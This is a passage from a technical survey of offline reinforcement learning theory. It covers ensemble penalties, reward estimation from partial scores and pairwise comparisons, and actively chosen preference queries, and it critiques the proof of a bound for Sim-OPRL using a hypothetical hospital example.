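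Ren and Xie describe the tabular rate as "now settled", and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* takes it as confirmation that the density ratio is the right measure of coverage for tabular problems. The general model-based bound is much weaker in this setting. Uehara and Sun's tabular result requires about $S^2AC/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ transitions, where $A$ is the number of actions and $C$ is again the density ratio, while Li and colleagues' discounted rate is $SC^*/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$. With 100 states, five actions and $\gamma = 0.95$, the first is 10,000 times the second. A large dynamics term may therefore reflect a loose proof more than a lack of data.

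### Ensemble penalties

Nobody can search the full set $\mathcal{T}$ when the models are neural networks. The usual substitute is an ensemble, a handful of networks fitted to the same logs from different random starting points. How much they disagree typically serves as the uncertainty $u(s,a)$ in a penalised reward like MOPO's (Yu and colleagues, 2020), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

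$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The telescoping lemma, run with the model first, gives the condition under which this is pessimism in the strict sense. Let $\hat{T}$ be the fitted model. The policy's value under $\hat{T}$ and $\tilde{r}$ is a lower bound on its true value if

$$\lambda u(s,a) \ge R_{\max}\|T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \hat{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)\|_1$$

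for every state and action that the policy visits in the model. In their proof, Pace and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ and let $u$ be $R_{\max}$ times the largest distance between any two models in $\mathcal{T}$. That is large enough whenever $\mathcal{T}$ contains the truth. An ensemble of five networks comes with no such assurance, because all five can be wrong in the same way.

Suppose the hospital considers a third treatment, C, which is not in the logs and has the same side effects as B. Its true success rate is 0.6, so starting with C is worth 0.78. The networks extrapolate from similar drugs and predict rates between 0.89 and 0.91. With $\lambda = 1$, their largest disagreement of 0.04 gives a penalty of $1.2 \times 0.04 = 0.048$. C then scores $1.02 - 0.048 = 0.972$, well above its true value, so the learner chooses it over B and loses 0.16.

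Setting $\lambda = 5$ would lower C's score to its true value of 0.78. But if the networks disagree just as much about B, where their average is correct, B's score falls from 0.94 to 0.70. If they agree about A, the learner then picks A and loses 0.06. In that case, no single $\lambda$ is right for both B and C, because the networks disagree equally about them but the errors are very different. The guarantee requires calibration, meaning that disagreement tracks the actual error closely enough for one multiplier to work everywhere.

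Researchers disagree about what the penalty measures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as ignorance due to limited data. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the largest standard deviation that any network predicts, and cites MOPO as precedent. That standard deviation includes the randomness of the environment. If a treatment succeeds half the time, the outcome's standard deviation and the penalty both stay at 0.5 however many records the hospital collects. The variance of the ensemble's combined predictions reflects both limited data and the environment's randomness, as *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* points out.

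Recent work also differs on how far to trust disagreement away from the data. *UNIQ* (2026) cites evidence that disagreement is low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones, as a penalty requires. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off* warns that predicted uncertainty may not match the true dynamics away from the data, and that the penalty needs careful tuning. Both can be true, since disagreement may rise on average but still be too low in particular states. Those states have a disproportionate effect because of the optimizer's curse. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off* trains policies with several levels of pessimism and chooses among them during later interaction with the environment, which a purely offline learner cannot do.

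The scale of the disagreement varies from task to task, and *UNIQ* addresses this with conformal calibration. In its basic form, this method compares predictions with held-out records and finds the number by which the disagreement must be multiplied to cover the error in, say, 95 per cent of them. The same multiplier then covers the error in about 95 per cent of new cases from the same distribution, whatever the networks' flaws. *UNIQ* applies the method to estimated values rather than transitions, but a dynamics penalty could use it too.

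A penalty calibrated on held-out records would still fall short of the lower bound that the proof requires. Covering 95 per cent of individual predictions is much weaker than covering every step of an episode. At that rate, if failures were independent, all 20 steps of a hospital stay would be covered only 36 per cent of the time. The held-out records also come from the behaviour policy, so the penalty is calibrated only where the data are already good. None of the records involves treatment C, so calibrating on them would not reveal that its penalty should be five times as large.

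## Bounding the reward error when the labels are already collected

Suppose clinicians have given numerical scores to 1,000 of a hospital's 100,000 logged decisions. All 100,000 transitions help estimate how patients respond to treatment, but only the 1,000 scored ones help estimate the reward. Scores are easier to analyse than comparisons because each one measures the reward of a single decision directly.

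### Numerical scores on part of the data

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this case for linear Markov decision processes. Their algorithm, Provable Data Sharing, fits the reward's coefficients $\hat\theta$ to the scored data by ridge regression and then subtracts a penalty:

$$\hat{R}(s,a) = \max\Big\{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\hat\theta - \alpha\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\; 0\Big\}.$$

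The matrix $\Lambda$ has the same form as in pessimistic value iteration but sums over only the scored data. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the true reward is very probably at least $\hat{R}$ everywhere. The algorithm assigns $\hat{R}$ to every transition, scored or not. It then runs pessimistic value iteration on the whole dataset, with a separate penalty for uncertainty about the next state.

If every state and action has its own feature and $\alpha = 1$, the penalty is 0.1 for an action with 99 scores and 0.5 for an action with three. If both actions' scores average 0.4, their pessimistic rewards are 0.3 and 0. An earlier method, unlabelled data sharing, gives every unscored transition a reward of 0. This is safe when rewards cannot be negative, but the error never shrinks, however much data the hospital collects.

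Let $N_0$ be the number of scored transitions and $N_1$ the number of unscored ones, with coverage coefficients $C_0$ and $C_1$. (Hu and colleagues use the reciprocals, so that larger values are better.) With rewards between 0 and 1, $H$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $\ell$ for logarithmic factors, their bound is

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le \underbrace{2cH^2\sqrt{\frac{d^3\,\ell}{N_0/C_0 + N_1/C_1}}}_{\text{dynamics term}} + \underbrace{4H\sqrt{\frac{d^2\,\ell\,C_0}{N_0}}}_{\text{reward term}}.$$

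Unscored data reduce only the dynamics term. Adding 99,000 unscored transitions to 1,000 scored ones with equal coverage cuts the dynamics term to a tenth of its original value and leaves the reward term unchanged. If the unscored data have a coverage coefficient ten times that of the scored data, the dynamics term falls only to 30 per cent of its original value. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the approach to kernel models, where the uncertainty of the reward again depends only on the scored data.

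The experiments are harder to interpret. In one test with a simulated walking robot, the reward-labeled data came from a random policy and the unlabeled data from an expert. Provable Data Sharing scored 101.4, plain reward prediction scored 95.3, and setting the missing rewards to zero scored 0.4. But a learner given the true reward for every transition scored only 15.8. That learner had no reward error, so Provable Data Sharing's lead over it must come from something else, such as how the altered rewards interact with the offline algorithm.

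The practical version also departs from the theory. It takes the lowest of ten networks' predictions and subtracts a multiple of the predictions' standard deviation. The multiplier is positive only if the average predicted reward is lower on the unscored data than on the scored data. When the unscored data was expert data, the multiplier was probably zero.

### A confidence set from comparisons

With comparisons, the learner can build a confidence set for the reward in the same way as for the transitions. Let $P_{\tilde R}(o_i)$ be the probability that the Bradley–Terry model with reward $\tilde{R}$ gives to the $i$-th answer, and let $\hat{R}_{\text{ML}}$ be the reward in the class $\mathcal{F}_R$ that makes all the answers most probable. The confidence set is

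$$\mathcal{R} = \Big\{\tilde{R} \in \mathcal{F}_R : \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{P_{\hat R_{\text{ML}}}(o_i)}{P_{\tilde R}(o_i)} \le \frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}_R|/\delta)}{K}\Big\}.$$

The argument based on Markov's inequality also applies with answers in place of next states, so $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Suppose the hospital knows everything except the size of treatment B's side-effect penalty, and considers the 50 values from 0 to 0.49. It asks 1,600 times about two patients who both recovered after the first round, one on A and one on B, and 52.5 per cent of the answers favour A. The best-fitting penalty is the true one, 0.1, but with $\delta = 0.05$ the set contains every value from 0 to 0.28. Starting with B is worth 1.04 minus the penalty, so its worst case is 0.76, while starting with A is worth 0.88. A pessimistic learner therefore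 picks A and loses 0.06, because starting with B is actually worth 0.94.

In that example, knowing the other rewards fixed the overall level. In general, we cannot detect a constant shift in the reward from comparisons. In the two-round problem, where the lowest possible return is 0.2, subtracting 0.1 from every reward keeps all returns non-negative. If the class contains this shifted reward, $L(\pi)$ is at least 0.2 below the true value of every policy, and no number of comparisons can bring the guarantee below 0.2.

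Zhan and colleagues remove the shift by subtracting the average reward over a fixed reference distribution of trajectories, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L(\pi) = \min_{\tilde{T}\in\mathcal{T},\,\tilde{R}\in\mathcal{R}}\Big(V^{\pi}_{\tilde T,\tilde R} - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\tilde{R}(\tau)\big]\Big).$$

Their algorithm, FREEHAND, picks the policy with the highest $L(\pi)$. They recommend using the logged trajectories as the reference. If the learner also knows the dynamics, the chosen policy is very probably no worse than current practice. The argument is the same as for the variant that Jiang and Xie discuss.

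This protection weakens when the learner must estimate the dynamics. FREEHAND evaluates the new policy in a model but the reference on real trajectories, so model errors do not cancel. Evaluating both in the same model, as in that variant, would restore the protection.

Finding the policy with the best worst case is computationally hard here too. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty for rewards that fit the answers badly, then alternating gradient steps on the policy and the reward.

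### From probability error to reward error

On the compared pairs, the rewards in $\mathcal{R}$ predict the probabilities of the clinicians' answers with mean squared error at most a constant times $\log(|\mathcal{F}_R|/\delta)/K$. But the loss depends on errors in reward, which can be large even when errors in probability are small. For example, clinicians prefer a trajectory with probability 0.993 if its return is higher by 5, and with probability 0.998 if it is higher by 6. An error of 1 in the reward difference then changes the prediction by less than half a percentage point, whereas the same error between equally good trajectories would change it by 23 points.

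The link constant κ is the largest factor by which this conversion can magnify an error. It is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible return differences:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{\min_{|x|\le R_{\max}}\sigma'(x)} = 2 + e^{R_{\max}} + e^{-R_{\max}}.$$

Zhan and colleagues' bound is proportional to κ, so the number of comparisons it requires is proportional to κ².

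| Largest difference in returns | κ | κ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 485 million |

The factor κ² overstates the difficulty, because answers to one-sided questions are also less noisy. If the probability is $p$, the slope is $p(1-p)$ and the observed frequency over $K$ answers has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. Dividing the standard error by the slope gives a reward error of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)K}$, which is at most $\sqrt{\kappa/K}$. The number of comparisons should therefore grow with κ, not κ². Ren and Xie obtain this dependence by working with the log-likelihood instead of converting it into an error in probability.

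Even κ is a worst case that applies only if the true difference and the candidate's difference are both near the end of the range. If the true difference is 0.5 and the candidate's is 5, the two predictions are 0.62 and 0.99, and the conversion factor is about 12 instead of 150.

Zhan and colleagues also consider comparisons of single actions, in which an expert sees one state and two treatments and picks the one with the higher return, assuming that every later decision is optimal. Here κ depends on how much a single action can change the return. With 20 steps and a reward of up to 1 at each step, κ is about 485 million for comparisons of whole trajectories, but 9.5 for comparisons of actions if no single action can lower the return by more than 2.

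The learner can then take the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state, without a transition model or pessimism. If the best action always beats the others by a fixed margin, the number of comparisons needed grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. However, the experts have to know the dynamics. If clinicians misjudge how patients respond to a drug, their answers contain that mistake and the guarantee does not cover it.

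### Linear rewards and single decisions

According to Zhan and colleagues, the only earlier guarantee for offline comparisons came from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume known dynamics and a reward that is linear in known features, and they use an ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood coefficients as the confidence set. Minimising a linear function over an ellipsoid gives an explicit penalty, so this version of pessimistic maximum likelihood needs no search over rewards:

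$$L(\pi) = \hat\theta^{\top}v_{\pi} - \rho\sqrt{v_{\pi}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v_{\pi}}.$$

Here $v_{\pi}$ is the difference in average features between the policy and the reference, $\rho$ sets the size of the ellipsoid, and $\Sigma$ is the sum of $vv^{\top}$ over the compared pairs, where $v$ is the difference between the features of the two items in a pair. The penalty has the same form as in Provable Data Sharing, but uses feature differences instead of features.

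Suppose each patient in a single-step problem gets treatment A, B or C, and A is the reference. Clinicians have compared A with B 100 times and B with C 25 times, but never A with C. The penalty is $\rho\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1\rho$ for B and $\rho\sqrt{1/100 + 1/25} \approx 0.22\rho$ for C. C has a finite penalty because B links it to the reference. If clinicians had never compared C with anything, only the range of rewards the learner considers possible would limit C's worst case.

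FREEHAND, by Zhan and colleagues, extends this approach to general reward classes and gives a smaller constant in the linear case. If the largest return is 2, the required number of comparisons contains a factor of at least $e^8 \approx 3{,}000$ in the earlier bound and $e^4 \approx 55$ in FREEHAND's.

In text generation, the dynamics are known exactly. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the text with that token added. The bound therefore has only a reward term. The learner can also treat a complete answer as one action, which makes the problem single-step. Both approaches still require coverage. If a policy is 1.1 times as likely as the logged one to choose each token of a 100-token answer, it is almost 14,000 times as likely to produce the whole answer.

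### Coverage of whole trajectories

If the learner must also estimate the dynamics, FREEHAND's guarantee is

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le \underbrace{\kappa\,C_R\sqrt{\frac{c\log(|\mathcal{F}_R|/\delta)}{K}}}_{\text{reward term}} + \underbrace{HR_{\max}C_T\sqrt{\frac{c\log(|\mathcal{F}_T|/\delta)}{N}}}_{\text{dynamics term}}.$$

The proof splits the loss in order A, so the reward term concerns trajectories in the true environment. For a candidate reward $\tilde{R}$, let $e(\tau) = R(\tau) - \tilde{R}(\tau)$ be its error on a trajectory. The coverage coefficient for the reward is

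$$C_R = \max\Bigg\{0,\; \sup_{\tilde R\in\mathcal{F}_R}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi^*}[e(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[e(\tau)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(e(\tau_1)-e(\tau_2))^2\big]}}\Bigg\},$$

where the denominator averages over the compared pairs. The numerator is the amount by which $\tilde{R}$ underrates the optimal policy relative to the reference. Multiplying the error on the data by $C_R$ therefore bounds the error that matters for the loss. If the reference is the optimal policy itself, $C_R$ is 0.

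If the reward class is unrestricted, $C_R$ can be as large as $\sqrt{C_{\text{traj}}}$, where $C_{\text{traj}}$ is the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the optimal policy and its probability in the data. This ratio compounds over the episode like importance sampling weights. A ratio of 2 at each step becomes $2^{20}$, about a million, over 20 steps.

Zhan and colleagues show that small ratios at each step are not enough for trajectory comparisons, even if the reward is a sum of one-step rewards. In a simple version of their construction with two rounds of treatment, every patient in the data got A once and B once, half in each order. Two rewards are possible, one that gives 1 for each use of A and one that gives 1 for each use of B.

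Every logged trajectory has a return of 1 under both rewards, so each comparison is equally likely to go either way and the answers can't be used to tell the rewards apart. The best policy gives the better treatment twice and earns 2. Any policy's returns under the two rewards sum to 2, so it falls at least 1 short of the best return under one of them. The per-step ratio is only 2, because each treatment makes up half the data in each round, but the ratio for whole trajectories is infinite, because no patient got the same treatment twice.

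A further lower bound shows that, for large $K$, the worst-case loss is at least of order $\sqrt{(C_{\text{traj}}-1)/K}$, so FREEHAND's dependence on the number of comparisons and on trajectory coverage is close to the best possible. But the data used to prove this bound contain only two trajectories, one repeating the first action at every step and the other repeating the second. The per-step ratio therefore equals the trajectory ratio, and only the coin-toss example shows a difference between the two measures.

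### When coverage of single steps is enough

Ren and Xie nevertheless prove guarantees for trajectory labels that depend only on the per-step ratio $C$. They rely on an inequality for any function $g$ of states and actions:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h} g(s_h,a_h)\Big]\Big)^2 \le H\,C\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\Big[\Big(\sum_{h} g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big].$$

If $g$ is the error in the one-step reward, this becomes a statement about coverage. With 20 steps and a per-step ratio of 2, the factor $HC$ is 40, whereas the trajectory ratio would be $2^{20}$, or about a million.

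The inequality requires the reward to be a sum of one-step rewards and the behaviour policy to be Markov, which means it chooses each action from the current state alone. The coin-toss example satisfies only the first condition. Its problem has a single state, so a Markov policy that chose A and B equally often would give a quarter of patients A twice. Let $g$ be the difference between the two possible rewards, which is 1 for A and −1 for B. Under this Markov policy, the sum of $g$ over two rounds is 2 or −2 with probability 1/4 each, and 0 otherwise. Its mean square is therefore 2 and the two rewards can be told apart from comparisons, whereas in Zhan and colleagues' data the sum is always 0.

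Adding the previous treatment to the state would make those logs Markov, but it would not help the learner, because no patient in the data got A after A and the per-step ratio would then be infinite. A hospital faces the same problem if its clinicians routinely switch drugs after a failure and the recorded state omits past drugs. The logs then appear to cover every drug at every step, but they lack combinations of drugs that the optimal policy needs.

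When both conditions hold, the inequality also improves FREEHAND's guarantee without changing the algorithm. If both trajectories in each pair come from the behaviour policy, which is also the reference, then $C_R \le \sqrt{HC/2}$. The following figures assume $R_{\max} = 1$, $c = 1$ and $\log(|\mathcal{F}_R|/\delta) = 10$, with 20 steps and a per-step ratio of 2.

| Basis for bounding $C_R$ | Bound on $C_R$ | Comparisons for a reward term of 0.1 |
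|---|---|---|
| Perfect coverage | 1 | 26,000 |
| Per-step ratio, additive reward, Markov behaviour policy | 4.5 | 520,000 |
| Trajectory ratio | 1,024 | 27 billion |

With perfect coverage and 1,000 comparisons, the reward term would be 0.51, compared with a dynamics term of 0.63 for 500 stays of 20 decisions under the same assumptions.

### One score for a whole trajectory

Ren and Xie's main theorem concerns a different kind of label, one numerical score per trajectory whose average equals the true return. With one-step rewards between 0 and 1 and $n$ scored trajectories, the loss is at most of order

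$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Their algorithm, OPAC, avoids estimating transitions. At each round it looks for a value function and a reward that fit the data but make the current policy look as bad as possible relative to the behaviour policy. It then shifts the policy towards the actions with higher estimated values. Like other value-based methods, it needs Bellman completeness for every reward in the class.

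Ren and Xie also prove a lower bound of order $H^2/\sqrt{n}$ for a problem with deterministic transitions, two actions and a per-step ratio of 2. Reaching a loss of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, compared with a known lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ when the learner sees every one-step reward. They attribute the extra factor of $H$ entirely to compressing $H$ rewards into one label.

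Part of that sample requirement comes from the label noise that the construction allows. Each label is either 0 or $H$, so its variance is of order $H^2$. If the label were the sum of $H$ independently noisy rewards, its variance would be of order $H$, and the same calculation would give $H^3/\varepsilon^2$.

The upper and lower bounds also match less closely than they appear to, because the upper bound omits the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. In the lower-bound construction, that logarithm is proportional to $H$, so including it would raise the upper bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{H}$.

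For comparisons, OPAC replaces the regression on scores with a logistic one, and the leading term becomes

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\kappa}{\eta^2}}\;H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

where $n$ is now the number of compared pairs and $\eta$ measures how sharply people respond to differences in return. The probability of preferring $\tau_1$ is $\sigma(\eta(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)))$, and κ is evaluated at the largest possible value of $\eta$ times the difference, which is $\eta H$.

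Ren and Xie say the horizon dependence is preserved up to constants of the preference model, but those constants also depend on the horizon. With 20 steps and $\eta = 1$, the first square root is about 31,000. With $\eta = 0.1$, κ is 9.5 and the square root falls to 44. But keeping κ fixed as episodes get longer requires $\eta$ to be proportional to $1/H$, and the bound then grows as $H^3$ instead of $H^2$. Rewards are hard to estimate from comparisons of long trajectories, either because the better trajectory is obvious or because each step has little influence on the answer.

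### Outcomes that are not sums

The per-step ratio is not enough when the objective is not a sum over steps. Ren and Xie study an all-success objective, which is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. In their construction, each step has two actions, and only one is right. The behaviour policy chooses between them at random, so the per-step ratio is 2, but with 20 steps only about one logged trajectory in a million succeeds.

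A failed trajectory rules out only one of the million possible sequences of right actions. With $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps, the worst-case expected loss is at least $\frac{1}{4}(1 - n\,2^{1-H})$. For 10,000 trajectories of 20 steps, this bound is 0.245, and bringing the loss below 1/8 takes at least about 260,000 trajectories. If the learner could see which steps had succeeded, a single trajectory would reveal the right action at every step.

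Ren and Xie show that some objectives other than sums remain learnable with an amount of data that grows polynomially in $H$. Both the outcome and the corresponding version of the Bellman backup have to preserve enough of the difference between one-step rewards. If a hospital records only whether a patient survived every stage of treatment, that outcome may not preserve enough of the difference, even if the records cover every treatment at every stage.

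## Bounding the reward error when the learner chooses the comparisons

Choosing questions at random can waste most of the clinicians' time. In the invented hospital, only 1% of the logged patients started with treatment B. If the learner draws pairs of trajectories at random from those logs, only about 2% of the pairs include exactly one patient who started with B, so only about 32 of 1,600 answers give information about B's first-round side effects. A learner that chooses its own questions could use all 1,600 to ask about those side effects.

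In every method where the learner chooses the comparisons, it fits a confidence set $\mathcal{R}_k$ to the answers so far, uses a query rule to pick the next pair of trajectories, asks a clinician which is better, and fits the set again. It repeats this until it has $K$ answers, then computes a policy offline. The answers contain no information about transitions, so they can shrink only the reward term.

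### Asking where the rewards disagree

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), by Shin, Dragan and Brown, introduced OPRL, which cuts the logged trajectories into snippets, estimates how valuable an answer about each pair would be, and asks about the pair with the highest estimate. After the last question, it labels every logged transition with the learned reward and runs any standard offline algorithm.

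Pace and colleagues analyse two versions. One draws logged pairs at random. The other asks about the pair with the greatest uncertainty,

$$u_k(\tau_1,\tau_2) = \max_{R_1,R_2\in\mathcal{R}_k}\big|P_{R_1}(\tau_1\succ\tau_2) - P_{R_2}(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)\big|,$$

which is the largest disagreement between two surviving rewards about how likely a clinician is to prefer $\tau_1$. According to their Theorem 5.1, the loss is very probably no more than FREEHAND's dynamics term plus a reward term of

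$$2\alpha\kappa\,C_R\sqrt{\frac{c\log(|\mathcal{F}_R|/\delta)}{K}}.$$

The coefficient $C_R$ is defined differently here than for FREEHAND. It is a ratio of average uncertainties, with trajectories of the optimal policy paired with reference trajectories in the numerator and random logged pairs in the denominator. The new factor is

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{average uncertainty of random logged pairs}}{\text{average uncertainty of the pairs asked about}},$$

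which equals 1 if the learner asks at random. Suppose the uncertainty is 0.02 for 90% of the logged pairs and 0.20 for the rest. Random pairs then average 0.038 and the most uncertain ones 0.20, so $\alpha$ is 0.19. The number of questions needed grows with $\alpha^2$, so by this theorem the learner would need only one twenty-eighth as many.

If all logged pairs are equally uncertain, $\alpha$ is 1 and choosing among them has no benefit. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) examines when choosing helps with language models, where the current policy may already supply many relevant answers to compare.

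The claim that $\alpha$ never exceeds 1 also has a problem. The chosen pairs are more uncertain than random ones when the learner chooses them, but the proof requires them to be more uncertain under the final confidence set, after the clinicians have answered. Suppose every logged pair has an uncertainty of 0.20 and depends on a separate unknown, and one answer reduces a pair's uncertainty to 0.15. If the learner has asked about a small share of the pairs, those pairs now average 0.15 while the logs as a whole still average almost 0.20, so $\alpha$ is about 1.3. Choosing uncertain pairs is therefore not guaranteed to help, although an advantage is plausible when informative pairs are rare, as with treatment B.

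### Asking only about policies that might be best

A learner can measure its uncertainty accurately and still ask about the wrong options. Suppose a patient needs one of ten treatments. Eight are poor, with returns between 0 and 2, and two are good, with returns between 3 and 4.

| Treatments compared | Possible difference in return | Possible probability of preferring the first | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
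| Two poor ones | −2 to 2 | 0.12 to 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Two good ones | −1 to 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.46 |
| A good one and a poor one | 1 to 4 | 0.73 to 0.98 | 0.25 |

A learner that always asks about what it is least sure of starts with the poor treatments, and keeps asking about them until it is about as sure of them as of the good ones. But no possible reward makes a poor treatment the best choice, so only the comparison between the two good ones matters. Estimating a difference near zero to within 0.2, at two standard errors, takes about 400 answers. Learning the whole reward to the same precision means estimating nine differences, which takes at least 3,600 answers.

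Yang and colleagues make the same point with an example that has four actions. Two end the episode with highly uncertain rewards, and the other two lead to states with high returns. A rule that chooses comparisons by reward disagreement compares the first two, although the best policy uses neither.

Pace and colleagues' own method, Sim-OPRL, avoids such questions with the candidate set. It works as follows:

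1. Fit a pessimistic model $\hat{T}$ to the logs.
2. For each reward in $\mathcal{R}_k$, find the policy that is best in $\hat{T}$. These policies form the candidate set $\Pi_k$.
3. Find the two candidates whose simulated trajectories have the highest average uncertainty $u_k$ when paired.
4. Simulate one trajectory from each and ask which is better.
5. Update the confidence set and return to step 2.

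After its last question, the learner picks the policy with the best worst-case value. In the example, the candidate set contains only the two good treatments, so every question compares those two.

The rule is optimistic about reward, because a policy counts as a candidate if any surviving reward makes it the best. But it is pessimistic about dynamics, because the policy has to be the best in a pessimistic model. It treats the two differently because clinicians' answers can resolve uncertainty about the reward but not about the dynamics. For example, no patient in the logs received treatment C. If the learner were also optimistic about dynamics, C's success rate could be anything up to 1, so a policy that starts with C might be a candidate and the learner would ask about C's side effects. The answers would be useless, because a pessimistic learner would never choose C. With a worst-case success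 rate of 0, starting with C is worth at most 0.4 even without side effects, while starting with A is worth 0.88.

A learner that can act in the environment has good reason to be optimistic about both the reward and the dynamics. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, proposed the optimistic online algorithm that Pace and colleagues adapted. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, give each plan a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the value estimates, and request comparisons of pairs that combine high predicted reward with high uncertainty. The bonus for uncertain dynamics is justified because carrying out an uncertain plan yields new transitions that can improve the dynamics model. They prove that total regret (the loss summed over episodes) grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the models are well calibrated and the errors in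 the value estimates also add up slowly enough.

In the practical version of Sim-OPRL, Pace and colleagues train five reward networks and one policy for each. The proof requires the set of candidate policies to contain $\pi_{\text{off}}$, the policy that is best in the pessimistic model under the true reward, but these five may not include it.

### Sim-OPRL's bound and its printed proof

Pace and colleagues' Theorem 6.1 has the same dynamics term as Theorem 5.1, but its reward term is

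$$2\kappa\sqrt{\frac{c\log(|\mathcal{F}_R|/\delta)}{K}}.$$

The bound has no coverage coefficient $C_R$, because the learner can simulate the trajectories it needs. With $R_{\max}=1$, $c=1$ and $\log(|\mathcal{F}_R|/\delta)=10$, reducing the reward term to 0.1 takes about 103,000 comparisons. FREEHAND needs 26,000 with perfect coverage and 520,000 under the per-step coverage assumed earlier. By these formulas, simulation reduces the number of comparisons only if FREEHAND's $C_R$ is above 2.

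The dynamics term also affects how many questions the learner needs. If the target loss is 0.30 and the dynamics term is 0.25, the reward term must be at most 0.05. If the dynamics term is 0.10, the reward term can be 0.20, which takes a sixteenth as many questions.

Pace and colleagues' proof starts from the reward error of $\pi_{\text{off}}$ on simulated trajectories, relative to a reference distribution $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. For the reference they use an equal mixture of trajectories from the two queried policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The proof then takes three steps:

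$$\text{reward term} \;\le\; \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{off}},\,\mu_{\text{ref}}}[u_K] \;\le\; \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1,\pi_2}[u_K] \;\le\; 2\kappa\sqrt{\frac{c\log(|\mathcal{F}_R|/\delta)}{K}}.$$

The first step converts an error in return differences into an error in predicted answers. The second step holds because all three policies are candidates and the learner chose $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ as the most uncertain pair. The third step uses the fact that every surviving reward predicts the collected answers well, but that fact alone does not prove it.

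### The average of a maximum

The likelihood bound limits the average error of each surviving reward separately. The uncertainty $u_K$ is a maximum over pairs of rewards, and a different pair may attain it for each question, so the average of these maxima can be far larger than the average error of any one reward.

Suppose a hospital must choose among a million treatments. One has a return of 1, the others have a return of 0, and nobody knows which is the good one. There are then a million possible reward functions. Any two of them disagree about only two treatments, so their average disagreement is tiny. But for every question, some of the possible reward functions disagree about the answer, so the maximum disagreement on each question, averaged over questions, is large.

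In this example the theorem fails, not just its proof. After 10,000 questions, the learner has asked about at most 20,000 treatments. The good one has at most a 2% chance of being among them. If it isn't, the learner knows nothing about which of the remaining treatments is good and almost certainly loses 1. Yet with $c=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, Theorem 6.1 bounds the loss by 0.42 with 95% probability. A larger constant $c$ would not fix this, because the bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of treatments, so a longer list of treatments would contradict the theorem again.

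With linear rewards and $d$ features, the proof omits a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. Suppose the comparisons divide evenly among the features. A surviving reward can have all of its error on one feature, where the error is then $\sqrt{d}$ times the reward's root-mean-square error over all the comparisons. A different reward can be the worst one for each feature, so the average of the worst errors is larger by the same factor. Pace and colleagues put the number of comparisons needed for a reward error of $\varepsilon$ at order $\kappa^2 d/\varepsilon^2$, but restoring the missing factor makes it $\kappa^2 d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

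Theorem 5.1, the bound for OPRL with random questions, has the same flaw because Pace and colleagues define $C_R$ with averages of maxima. The repair is simpler here. FREEHAND's definition computes the ratio for each reward separately and then takes the largest, and using it fixes the bound without an extra factor.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Each question depends on the earlier answers, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ change from round to round, but Pace and colleagues also treat the questions as independent draws from one distribution.

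The confidence set remains valid when the learner chooses the comparisons. Conditional on the history so far, the ratio of a candidate reward's probability for the next answer to the true probability still averages 1, so the argument based on Markov's inequality still shows that the set contains the true reward. But accuracy on past questions no longer guarantees accuracy on new ones, since a reward can fit every earlier answer and still be badly wrong about a pair unlike any the learner has asked about.

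To repair this gap and the previous one, the proof needs a limit on how many questions can remain uncertain after the learner has fitted all the earlier answers. The eluder dimension (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) provides one. Each reward implies a difference in return between a question's two trajectories, and two rewards' disagreement on the question is how far apart these differences are. A question is $\varepsilon$-dependent on a group of earlier questions if any two rewards whose squared disagreements on the group sum to at most $\varepsilon^2$ disagree by at most $\varepsilon$ on the new question. The eluder dimension $d_E$ is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$, no question is $\varepsilon'$-dependent on those before it.

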